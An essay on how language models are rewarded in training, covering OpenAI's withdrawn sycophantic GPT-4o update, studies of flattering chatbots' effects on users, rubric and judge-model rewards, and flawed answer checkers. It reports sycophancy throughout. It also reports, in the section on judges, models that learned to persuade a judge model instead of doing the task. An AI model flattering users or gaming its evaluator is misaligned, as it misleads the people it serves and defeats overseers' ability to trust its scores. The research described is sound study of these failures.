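In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after giving such ratings a larger role. The update, fully released on 25 April, was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with or flattered people too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

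The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as for being correct, being safe and being liked by users. The update described in the account added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed its changes had together weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

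This can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a fifth of the weight, the frank reply earns 0.66 overall and the flattering one 0.58. If they have two-fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.62.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show what effect the ratings had on their own.

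Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and the results were good on thumbs ratings, choices between replies and amount of use. This test was poorly suited to catching the fault, because a model that has learned to win approval will also do well on a test that measures approval. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases on the basis of such judgements if necessary, even when the measurements look good.

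An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

Ratings can also fail because they contain little information. On the Chai app, 84 percent of rated replies received the maximum four stars. Choosing replies that a reward model predicted would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, which could have been due to chance.

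### What people say when the conversation is over

People tend to prefer a flattering model even when they are surveyed after the whole conversation, which gives them more time to think than a button beside each reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

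Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were about 13 percent more willing to use the model again. In the live conversations, flattered participants judged themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Rewarding a model for user satisfaction would therefore have favoured the flattering model, even though it made people less willing to reconcile.

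Asking people whether the chatbot was honest might not help, because participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest". The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The woman can't rate a reply lower for ignoring her brother's reasons if she hasn't thought of them.

Flattery of this kind is common outside experiments. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

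The experiments had no neutral model, so disapproval could account for part of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o and choose which to continue with. The flattering version won 54.6 percent of the choices. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

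Nearly half of the participants did not choose the flatterer, so rewarding stated satisfaction would not replace every friend with a flatterer. But if developers train one model for everybody, the largest group's preference could determine how it talks to everyone.

### Well-being weeks later

A developer could instead wait and ask how people's lives are going. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in a three-week trial, randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to the flattering, neutral or challenging version, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters, many involving something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

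The flattering version made people feel better after each conversation than the other two did. After three weeks, however, its users were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers attribute part of the difference to users comparing the chatbot with people they knew, because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot.

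The version a delayed reward would favour depends on what users are asked. The three versions did not differ in their effects on general emotional well-being, so a reward based on that would have been about the same for the flatterer and the friend. A reward based on satisfaction with one's social life would have been lower for the flatterer, but the comparison was with a neutral AI, so it does not show that disagreement does people good. The lower score is also open to interpretation, because a woman who finds her brother less understanding than her chatbot may be holding him to an unreasonable standard, or he may in fact not be very understanding.

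In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied models that use humour, simulated emotion and talk about themselves to befriend the user. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

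In the first conversation, people rated the befriending versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the befriending versions also grew sadder about conversations ending, and did so faster than other users. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will later approve of such behaviour.

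These trials can compare finished models, but their results are hard to turn into rewards. The difference in social satisfaction was about 0.2 standard deviations. By the formula for comparing tutors, a researcher would need about 390 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting it. Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each reply it compares, and someone who has had twelve long conversations can't say which replies made the difference.

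### Crediting a reply for what follows

One solution is to simulate what happens next. In Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, a reply's reward depends on where the conversation goes after it:

1. The model in training writes a reply.
2. Another language model, playing the user, continues the conversation with it for a few turns. This happens several times, with different results.
3. The program scores each complete conversation.
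4. The reply's reward is the average of these scores.

If g is the user's goal, the score of a complete conversation t is

R(t) = success(t, g) − length penalty(t) + judge's score(t)

Suppose someone asks for help with an article. If the assistant replies with a full draft, the conversations that follow score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If it instead asks who will read the article, they score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Averaging these scores gives the draft a reward of 0.5 and the question 0.7. A reward based only on the immediate reply might have given the question almost nothing, since it contains no article.

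In a trial with 201 people writing documents, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. It works well for such tasks because the program can compare the final document, code or answer with a reference. A chat about a quarrel has no reference, so the first term drops out, leaving a penalty for length and a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, which is a judgement of manner. The simulations that Wu and colleagues compared also covered only the next one to three turns, which would not include the woman's telephone call to her brother.

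*RLHS* (2025) extends the idea to consequences outside the conversation. When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser may have influenced that prediction. *RLHS* instead simulates what happens after the advice and collects ratings once people have seen the simulated outcome. It argues on theoretical grounds that hindsight generally makes rewards match people's interests better. This can work where a program can predict the consequences, but a simulated brother's reaction is a guess, like the simulated moods used to train emotional support.

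### Users as judges of their own conversations

One reason to rely on users is that anyone else may be worse placed to decide what makes a conversation good. Shi and Yu call users the "ultimate evaluators" of a dialogue system. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The woman may already know that she was unkind and want one evening of sympathy before she apologises. A company that trained its chatbot to correct her would replace her idea of a good conversation with its own.

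If feeling understood is part of what she came for, as the constitutive view of counselling holds, then her report that she felt understood is close to the best evidence anyone could have that she got it. She is less able to judge whether the advice was fair, because that depends on her brother's side of the story, which a flatterer leaves out.

Defenders can accept this and suggest asking her again later. By then she may have heard from her brother, and the novelty of the chatbot will have worn off. Kirk and colleagues' results support the point about novelty, since the early enthusiasm for befriending models mostly faded within a month. Asking again keeps the user in charge and uses her later impressions to correct her first ones.

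### When users disagree with their later selves

It works best when the later judgement is based on better information. If the woman discovers she promised months ago to invite the children, her second opinion of the flatterer should replace her first.

Other disagreements do not come from new facts. Suppose she gives the flatterer 9 out of 10 and the friend 5 on the evening, then gives them 4 and 8 a month later. If both dates count equally, the two tie at 6.5. More weight on the evening favours the flatterer, and more on the later date favours the friend. Both sets of ratings are hers, so "let the user decide" does not settle how to weight them. It also does not settle whether to ask her after a month or after ten years.

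Her reactions may not change in the same direction. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to find the befriending models less engaging but grew sadder about losing them. A reward for enjoyment would therefore favour befriending less in the fourth week than in the first, while a reward for attachment would favour it more.

The later judgement can also be a product of the conversations it is meant to assess. L. A. Paul discusses the general problem of experiences that change what people care about in *Transformative Experience* (2014). After a month of hearing that her brother is selfish, the woman may feel certain that she was right, never ring him and give the flatterer 9 again, so waiting would have corrected nothing. The friend might equally have talked her round, and her gratitude to the friend would then be partly the friend's work.

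Most people would trust her gratitude to the friend more than her gratitude to the flatterer. They could defend this by pointing out that the friend told her how the quarrel looked to her brother and left her to think about it, while the flatterer kept that from her. But this reason comes from how each of them talked to her, and her ratings can't provide it, no matter when she gives them.

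## What happens when a model is rewarded for manner directly?

If the friend's advice about the wedding deserves more trust than the flatterer's because of how the friend gave it, a developer could directly reward how a model talks or writes instead of looking for later results. The two main methods use a judge model, which either scores each response against written criteria, as in the gates that stopped tutors from handing over solutions, or picks the better of two responses.

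### Scoring against written criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* argues that dividing quality into separate criteria makes it possible to check quality where no verifiable reward exists. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions in this way:

1. Before training, a strong language model reads each question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for a good response. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
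2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the question.
3. A judge model decides whether each response meets each criterion.
4. A program turns these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the model.

If w₁ to wₖ are the weights of the criteria, and each c is 1 when the response meets that criterion and 0 when it does not, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

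An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The reward for a correct sum is a special case of this formula, with "gives the right answer" as the only criterion.

In a second version, the judge model read the whole rubric and response and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher than one trained on direct ratings without a rubric.

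That result is about medicine and is weak evidence about style. One of the training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The two criteria with the most weight are that the response applies the right formula and recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. Anyone with the reference answer can check both without judging the writing. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so it suits a model trained on rubrics, although the same method brought a smaller gain of up to 7 percent on multiple-choice science questions.

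The reference answers also helped, though a letter of condolence has no such reference answer. In a further experiment, the model scored 23.9 percent on HealthBench questions after training on direct ratings, 32.0 percent with rubrics a language model wrote without reference answers, and 35.9 percent with rubrics based on reference answers.

### An obituary that meets every criterion

Suppose a family asks for an obituary of a woman who worked in an insurance office for thirty years. The job bored her, and she spent her evenings on an allotment, where she taught half the street to grow leeks. One draft gives her dates, job and relatives, and adds that she was kind and loved her garden. Another leaves out the office and describes her passing leeks over the fence to neighbours who had not asked for any. Suppose nearly everyone who knew her prefers the second draft.

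| Criterion | Weight | Flat obituary | Better obituary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her name, age and date of death | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes her career | 2 | Yes | No |
| Names her surviving family | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Says something about her character | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/8 = 1.0 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Training with these rewards would therefore make the flat kind more common.

No set of positive weights can rank the better obituary above the flat one, because the flat one meets every criterion that the better one meets, and one more. The better obituary is good partly because it leaves something out, but when the criteria are a list of things to include, an omission can only lower the score.

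The family could add a fifth criterion, that the obituary contains a detail that could be true only of her. If this criterion has a weight above 2, the better draft scores higher. But a model in training can learn to add one unusual detail to an otherwise flat obituary, which meets all five criteria and scores 1.0 again. The family could instead ask for an obituary that "brings her to life". A good judge would then choose the right draft, but only by deciding how well each is written, which is the judgement the list was supposed to replace.

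The rubric is still useful for catching an obituary that gives the wrong date of death or omits a daughter. It works less well for choosing between drafts without such errors, which are most of what a capable model will produce.

### Criteria for each request

A defender of rubrics could say that the obituary had the wrong rubric, because "Describes her career" is a sensible criterion for most obituaries but a poor one for hers. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than criteria written for each question because they missed what particular questions required.

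A rubric for her obituary might leave out the office if the family had said it bored her. But whoever writes the criteria before seeing any drafts has to foresee what a good writer might do, and the scene at the fence may be a good idea that nobody had until someone wrote the draft.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, accept that criteria scored one at a time can miss how the qualities of a response work together. They write a rubric for each request in advance, but they also have a judge model rate the response as a whole. Where a request contains requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, they add a score for those. Without such requirements, the reward is

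R = (rubric score + α × overall score) / (1 + α)

where α sets how much the overall score counts. Suppose the judge gives the flat obituary 0.5 overall and the better one 0.9.

| α | Flat obituary | Better obituary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The better obituary gets the higher reward when α is above 0.625, but Weng and colleagues gradually reduced α during training. A model trained on their schedule could therefore learn to write the better obituary early and later be pushed back towards the flat one.

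On a creative-writing benchmark, the method raised the scores of four models by between 2.9 and 20.4 points out of 100. Like the reward, the benchmark score comes from a judge model, so the gains show that models rewarded by one judge also scored higher with another. This is weaker evidence than ratings from a panel of readers would be.

### Comparing whole texts

Many people can tell that the second obituary is better before they can say why. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar ability. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and selected the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the selected stories better than single attempts by the same model. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

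Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, built a reward on comparisons of this kind:

1. The model in training writes a group of drafts, such as 16, for one request.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. A judge model compares each draft with the reference. It writes down principles that suit the request and the two texts, then a critique, and then a score from 0 to 10 for each text.
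4. A draft that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other draft gets −1.
5. If 13 or more of the 16 results are the same, the program discards the request, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

If the judge consistently ranks four drafts in the order A, B, C, D, the advantage of each draft depends on which one the program happens to pick.

| Reference | A | B | C | D |
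|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Average | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

A single comparison can mislead, since C gets +1 if the reference is D. Over many requests the errors tend to cancel out, and comparing each draft with one reference takes far fewer judgements than comparing every pair. The reference also improves as the model does. Jia and colleagues considered using the best draft from an earlier round, but a quickly improving model would soon beat it too easily.

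The Writing-Zero paper compares this method with GRPO and an ordinary reward model, which scores each draft on its own. Some responses from the model trained with the ordinary reward model turned into unreadable gibberish, and on average 22 percent of a response explained how well it had met the request, against 4 percent for Writing-Zero. Yet that model scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. On the company's own test, scored by a model trained to match human preferences, Writing-Zero led by 3.84 to 2.83.

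Human evaluators saw a smaller difference. Jia and colleagues also applied both methods to a model that had already learned from examples of good responses. On 166 requests, evaluators preferred the version trained by comparison 28 times and the version trained with the ordinary reward model 18 times, and called the other 120 a tie. That margin could easily be due to chance.

The judge was not very accurate. On two collections of human preferences between pieces of Chinese writing, it chose the preferred text 57.5 and 54.8 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The ordinary reward model reached 64.7 and 62.8 percent, but the model trained with it did worse on the company's test. A judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from that judge, because during training the model produces texts that the set's creators did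 not anticipate.

### Changing the criteria during training

Motwani and colleagues also measured what happens when a model trains too long on one criterion, such as a coherent plot. Its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality rose for only about 100 training steps and then declined, presumably because the model was improving the plot at the expense of everything else.

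To remedy this, they add a new criterion every 100 steps. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair in a group of eight stories on each criterion introduced so far. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other stories that it beats. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally, so with five criteria each older one has a weight of 0.125.

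Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5 percent of the time. This is better evidence than a judge model's approval, but the annotators did not compare different training methods. To do that, Motwani and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare stories from each trained version with the untrained model's. The table shows how often each version won.

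| | Each story scored on its own | Stories compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added during training | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding the criteria gradually raised the win rate by only 4.3 points with pairs and lowered it slightly without them. Across three random orders of the criteria, the win rate ranged from 73.9 to 81.0 percent, so the order seems to have mattered more than the gradual introduction.

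On health questions, by contrast, scoring each response on its own worked nearly as well as comparing pairs. When criteria were added gradually, scores improved by 13.4 percent with individual scoring and 14.6 percent with pairs, against 8.3 percent for a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can decide whether a response lists a treatment's side effects without looking at any other response, but it is easier to decide whether a story has a clear structure when there is another story to compare it with.

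### Judges that a model learned to deceive

All of these methods depend on a judge model, so they are open to reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily this happens. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as correct. It scored a large collection of responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from examples of the large model's reasoning.

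The researchers then used each small judge to train other models, and checked the results with the large judge. Models trained by judges that did not reason soon learned to game them, so their scores from the small judge rose towards the maximum while their scores from the large judge fell. Using a bigger judge for training delayed this but did not prevent it.

With judges that reasoned, both scores rose. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained by one of these judges, scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge. That was higher than several of the leading models of 2025. But in all of the hundred or so examples the researchers inspected, the model had not done what the user asked. It had instead written text that persuaded the judge to give it a high score.

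Liu and colleagues rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, and it still gave high scores. They also tested two of the remedies proposed for rubrics:

- *Criteria for each request.* They gave judges that did not reason a rubric for every request, written by the large judge. The rubrics brought the judges' scores closer to the large judge's, but models still learned to game them.
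- *Comparison.* They trained judges to choose between two responses. Models gamed the ones that did not reason, while a judge that reasoned produced a model that scored 90.8 percent on the creative-writing benchmark, again by deceiving the judge.

Before this training began, the judges agreed with the large judge to a similar degree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the largest judge that did not reason scored 0.88, and the judge behind the 89.6 percent result scored 0.86. These scores did not predict how differently the models they trained would behave.

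Even so, the experiment does not show that manner is impossible to judge. Any reader could see, without relying on taste, that a model asked for an essay had not written one. Training had led the models to exploit a weakness that several judges shared. Their scores from the large judge began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps of training. A shorter run might have ended before anyone had reason to look, and a developer who saw only the benchmark score would have concluded that a small model had become an excellent writer.

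Motwani and colleagues trained for more than 1,000 steps without a similar collapse, and their annotators confirmed that the stories had improved. The researchers used a different judge, different tasks and changing criteria, so it is unclear which of these prevented a collapse.

### Can good manner be written down?

If the criteria are the problem, better ones might solve it. Few organisations have put more effort than OpenAI into describing how a model should write and talk. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, an earlier version had one section on a warm and empathetic conversational style and another on formatting and delivery, including when to use bullet points.

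In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it emphasises values because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

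Lawyers would call this a choice between rules and standards. "Drive below 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. A camera can enforce the rule, but 30 is too fast on ice and needlessly slow on an empty road. The standard works in all conditions, but somebody has to judge whether the driver was careful.

Anyone writing instructions about manner faces the same choice. "Use no more than three bullet points" can be checked by counting, but some excellent answers will break it. "Act with care" is hard to fault, but "care", like "tactful", has no neutral equivalent. More detailed rules can reduce the number of bad fits, but they make the list longer and add exceptions. Aristotle thought that no such list would ever be complete. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it is not easy to define how angry someone may be before deserving blame, because it depends on the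 particular case and the decision rests with perception.

OpenAI's revision supports Aristotle only modestly. The company may have dropped the rules because newer models no longer need them. The Model Spec also describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not the rewards it uses in training, so the company may still score responses against long lists of detailed criteria.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects to the word "style". The previous version had whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", which the new one plays down, and Mowshowitz argues that loving humanity "is not a ‘style’ to then retire". Someone who regards kindness as an addition to a useful answer can reasonably leave it to the user's preferences. But the constitutive view of counselling holds that kindness is part of good help, and on that view a document that describes good help should include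 it.

Telling a judge model that an obituary should show care for the family may still help it detect things it would otherwise miss. But the less the written criteria determine the score, the more the reward depends on the judge's own preferences.

### Loss of variety

A judge's slight preference can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores. If the judge gives solemn obituaries 7.1 and humorous ones 7.0, training favours the solemn ones as strongly as it would if the scores were 9 and 2. After many updates humorous obituaries become rare, and once a group contains none, comparing its members can't bring them back. Comparing drafts in pairs has the same effect if the judge always picks the solemn one, however slight its preference. The change will be noticeable only to someone who reads many obituaries, such as an editor at a newspaper that prints forty a week.

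Motwani and colleagues measured the loss with *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when nearly all the probability is on one. Training on a fixed rubric left the model with 73 percent of its original entropy, and it repeated phrases more often. Their own method preserved 93 percent.

Models also lose variety when the reward doesn't depend on a judge's taste. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) started with a model that could solve problems in SQL, a language for querying databases, in five different styles. After the researchers trained it with GRPO, most of the 32 answers they sampled for each question were in a single style. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this does little to stop the model from dropping kinds of answers it used to give. A version that penalised dropping them preserved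 much more of the variety.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training methods that aim only to raise a single number, such as GRPO, inherently reduce the variety of a model's outputs. If so, the outputs may become alike because of the training method, with the judge's preferences determining what they converge on.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety, reports that models trained independently by different developers also give similar responses to open-ended requests. It adds that essays people wrote with the help of a model trained on human preferences varied less in meaning than those written with a model without that training. Shared tastes among judges or shared training data could produce such similarities.

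To separate the causes, researchers could train several copies of one model by the same method, each with a different judge, and compare how much the outputs vary within each copy and between copies. If each copy became repetitive in its own way, the judges' tastes would be determining the style. If all the copies developed the same style, the cause would more likely be the original model or something the judges had in common.

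Trainers can also reward variety itself. A score for a single text cannot measure variety, so *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes rewards that depend on a whole group of stories, combined with a check that each one is good enough. The program must then measure how different two stories are, and it may count differences that no one wants. For example, a comic obituary for a child would add variety to a newspaper's obituary page, and only the quality check would exclude it.

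## Do verifiable rewards avoid subjective judgement?

If a judge model's slight preference for solemn obituaries can train a model to stop writing humorous ones, a developer may want a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Advocates describe verifiable rewards as rewards of this kind. In a December 2025 review of the year's progress, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called them "objective (non-gameable)". He argued that developers could train models on them for much longer than on human preferences, and that this longer training explained most of the models' gains that year.

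In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, another AI researcher, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions for this. The first, which he labels "objective truth", is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". The other four are that checking a solution takes seconds, a program can check many solutions at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse.

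In 2024, Karpathy asked how anyone could objectively reward a model for telling a joke. His other examples were summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, and rewriting Java code in Python. These tasks differ in how objectively they can be checked. A programmer can run the Java and Python versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so that task has an independent outcome. Questions about the original article can test part of a summary. An audience's laughter can also be observed, but people sometimes laugh out of politeness, and two people who both laughed can disagree about whether the joke was good.

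Calling a score "objective" can mean that a program gives the same response the same score every time, whoever runs it. It can also mean that the score measures whether the response is in fact good, rather than somebody's opinion of it. A program that awards an essay a point for every comma is objective only in the first sense.

### Decisions behind a sorted list and a sum

Whoever writes a check for whether surnames are in alphabetical order has to choose a convention. German dictionaries file "Müller" as if it were spelled "Muller", while German telephone books have traditionally filed it as "Mueller". Dutch directories list "De Vries" under V, and Belgian ones list it under D. Once the convention is chosen, an inspector can mark every list right or wrong without making any further choice.

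Developers also choose which tasks to train on. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, studied four collections of mathematics problems used in training. All the answers were short, and the creators of most of them had deliberately picked problems a program could check. A model trained on these problems gets no practice at explaining a proof to a confused pupil. Wei observes that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions, and that others would struggle to become popular. AI's success on benchmarks is therefore partly success on tasks people picked because they were easy to verify.

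Checking an answer against a reference still requires judgement. If the reference answer is 1/3, a pupil who writes 12/36 has given the same number, but a teacher giving a lesson on simplifying fractions would mark it wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of programs that check mathematical answers, treats rejecting an unreduced fraction as a mistake by the program, but elsewhere describes unreduced fractions as "mathematical non-equivalences". This inconsistency is easy to miss because whether 12/36 is acceptable depends on the purpose of the exercise.

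For code, someone has to decide which tests to run. If no test includes a repeated surname, a sorting program that deletes repeats would pass. Xin cites a 2026 finding by Rajan that 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repairs, accept incorrect solutions. More tests would catch many of these solutions, but people would still have to decide whether a program must handle a billion names, and how quickly.

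Tests can also miss qualities that engineers care about, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with manual review of the same code. METR suspected that models do much better on work a program can score. That might help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage tasks that take a person about an hour, even though developers in a METR trial had worked more slowly with AI than without it.

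Even the number attached to a wrong answer is a choice. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for saying that it doesn't know, and −c for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, the average reward for guessing is

p − c(1 − p)

This is more than 0 when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 0, as in the usual reward of 1 or nothing, a model never loses by guessing. With c = 1 it should guess only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with c = 4 only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. The makers of a quiz game and of a program that calculates medicine doses would want different values of c, and we cannot choose between those values by arithmetic. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models to abstain at the right times as well as to be accurate,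 which requires this kind of decision.

### What audits of verifiers have found

Xin tested four programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. The test used 4,990 reference answers, rewritten according to 43 fixed rules. Some of these rules, such as adding a full stop at the end, don't change an answer's meaning. If a program rejects an answer rewritten by one of those rules, the rejection is a mistake, and nobody has to make a judgement to establish that.

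The programs accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of such answers. One program gave different results for 49.9 percent of them under two settings. Under its default setting, 93.0 percent of the failures came from spaces and punctuation rather than difficult mathematics.

Other rules turned a right answer into a wrong one, for example by adding 1. Three of the programs rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth accepted a number if its relative difference from the reference was no more than one part in ten thousand:

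|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

The permitted error therefore grows with the number.

| Reference answer | Answer given | Relative difference | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 78 | 1.3% | No |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.1% | No |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | Yes |
| 250,000 | 250,020 | 0.008% | Yes |

The program accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more.

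Huang and colleagues tested three widely used programs on answers that models had written, with much better results. When one of the programs accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99 percent of the time. The two studies are compatible, because Xin constructed near misses and models' answers aren't often off by exactly one. A model would also have to produce almost exactly the right answer to benefit from the tolerance. Xin didn't train any models, so the audit doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit it.

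The more common fault was rejecting right answers. The programs rejected about 14 percent of them on average, some because the answer was written as "180 minutes" when the reference answer was "3 hours". The programs did worse with stronger models, partly because those models solved harder problems whose answers the rules handled badly.

Huang and colleagues also tried language models as verifiers, which recognised more of the right answers than fixed rules did. Some improved training by more than 3 points over those rules. But inserting blank characters or garbled text could fool most of them, and one that the researchers had trained to be more accurate was easier to exploit during training. Like the judge models that rewarded persuasion instead of essays, these verifiers seemed reliable until another model was trained against them. Karpathy's "non-gameable" therefore describes some verifiers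 much better than others, even when every problem has a definite answer.

### Errors and judgements

If a question asks how many people live in a town, it is an error for the grading program to accept 10,001 in place of 10,000. Anyone who wanted the exact number would agree once they saw the example, and could correct the program without changing their mind about what a good answer is. The same is true if the program rejects an answer because it ends in a full stop.

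Choosing a tolerance for a measurement is a judgement that better programming can't remove. If the reference value for the acceleration due to gravity is 9.81 metres per second squared, a physics teacher may accept 9.8 and an instrument maker may not. They can know all the same facts and still choose differently, because they want the number for different purposes.

Many criticisms of verifiable rewards concern errors, which can be fixed only after someone finds them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a model's reward can rise while its answers become less correct, and that what developers observe during training is not, in general, enough to reveal this. Suppose a verifier accepts 60 of a model's 100 answers. The record of rewards is the same whether all 60 are right or only 40 are.

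Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the answers by other means and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, auditing only part of the data was enough to reduce the number of wrong answers that earned a reward and increase the number of right ones. An auditor can check a sum by adding up the numbers again, but can only offer another opinion on a condolence letter.

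### What "verifiable" means in the four tasks

When people call a reward for writing, tutoring, counselling or conversation verifiable, they may mean that a program checks part of the response, that someone measures a later effect, or that a model's judgement is expressed as a number. The table gives an example of each.

| Task | A checkable part | A later effect | A model's opinion as a number |
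|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The obituary gives the right date of death | Buyers of a bookcase manage to build it | A judge model gives a story 8 out of 10 |
| Tutoring | The tutor's messages do not contain the final answer | The pupil solves new problems a month later | A judge model decides that the tutor gave too much away |
| Counselling | A reply to someone in danger includes the number of a crisis line | The client reports fewer symptoms after three months | A simulated client's mood is 75 out of 100 |
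| Conversation | The chatbot gets the name of the user's brother right | The user returns on the thirtieth day | A judge model rates the chat as engaging |

The checkable facts about a response are often important, but the flat obituary got all of them right. Checking can also be slow. Wei points out that checking all the statements in an essay may take longer than writing it.

A later effect is a fact too, even when it depends on what a client reports, as a depression score does. It can also be slow to appear. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test.

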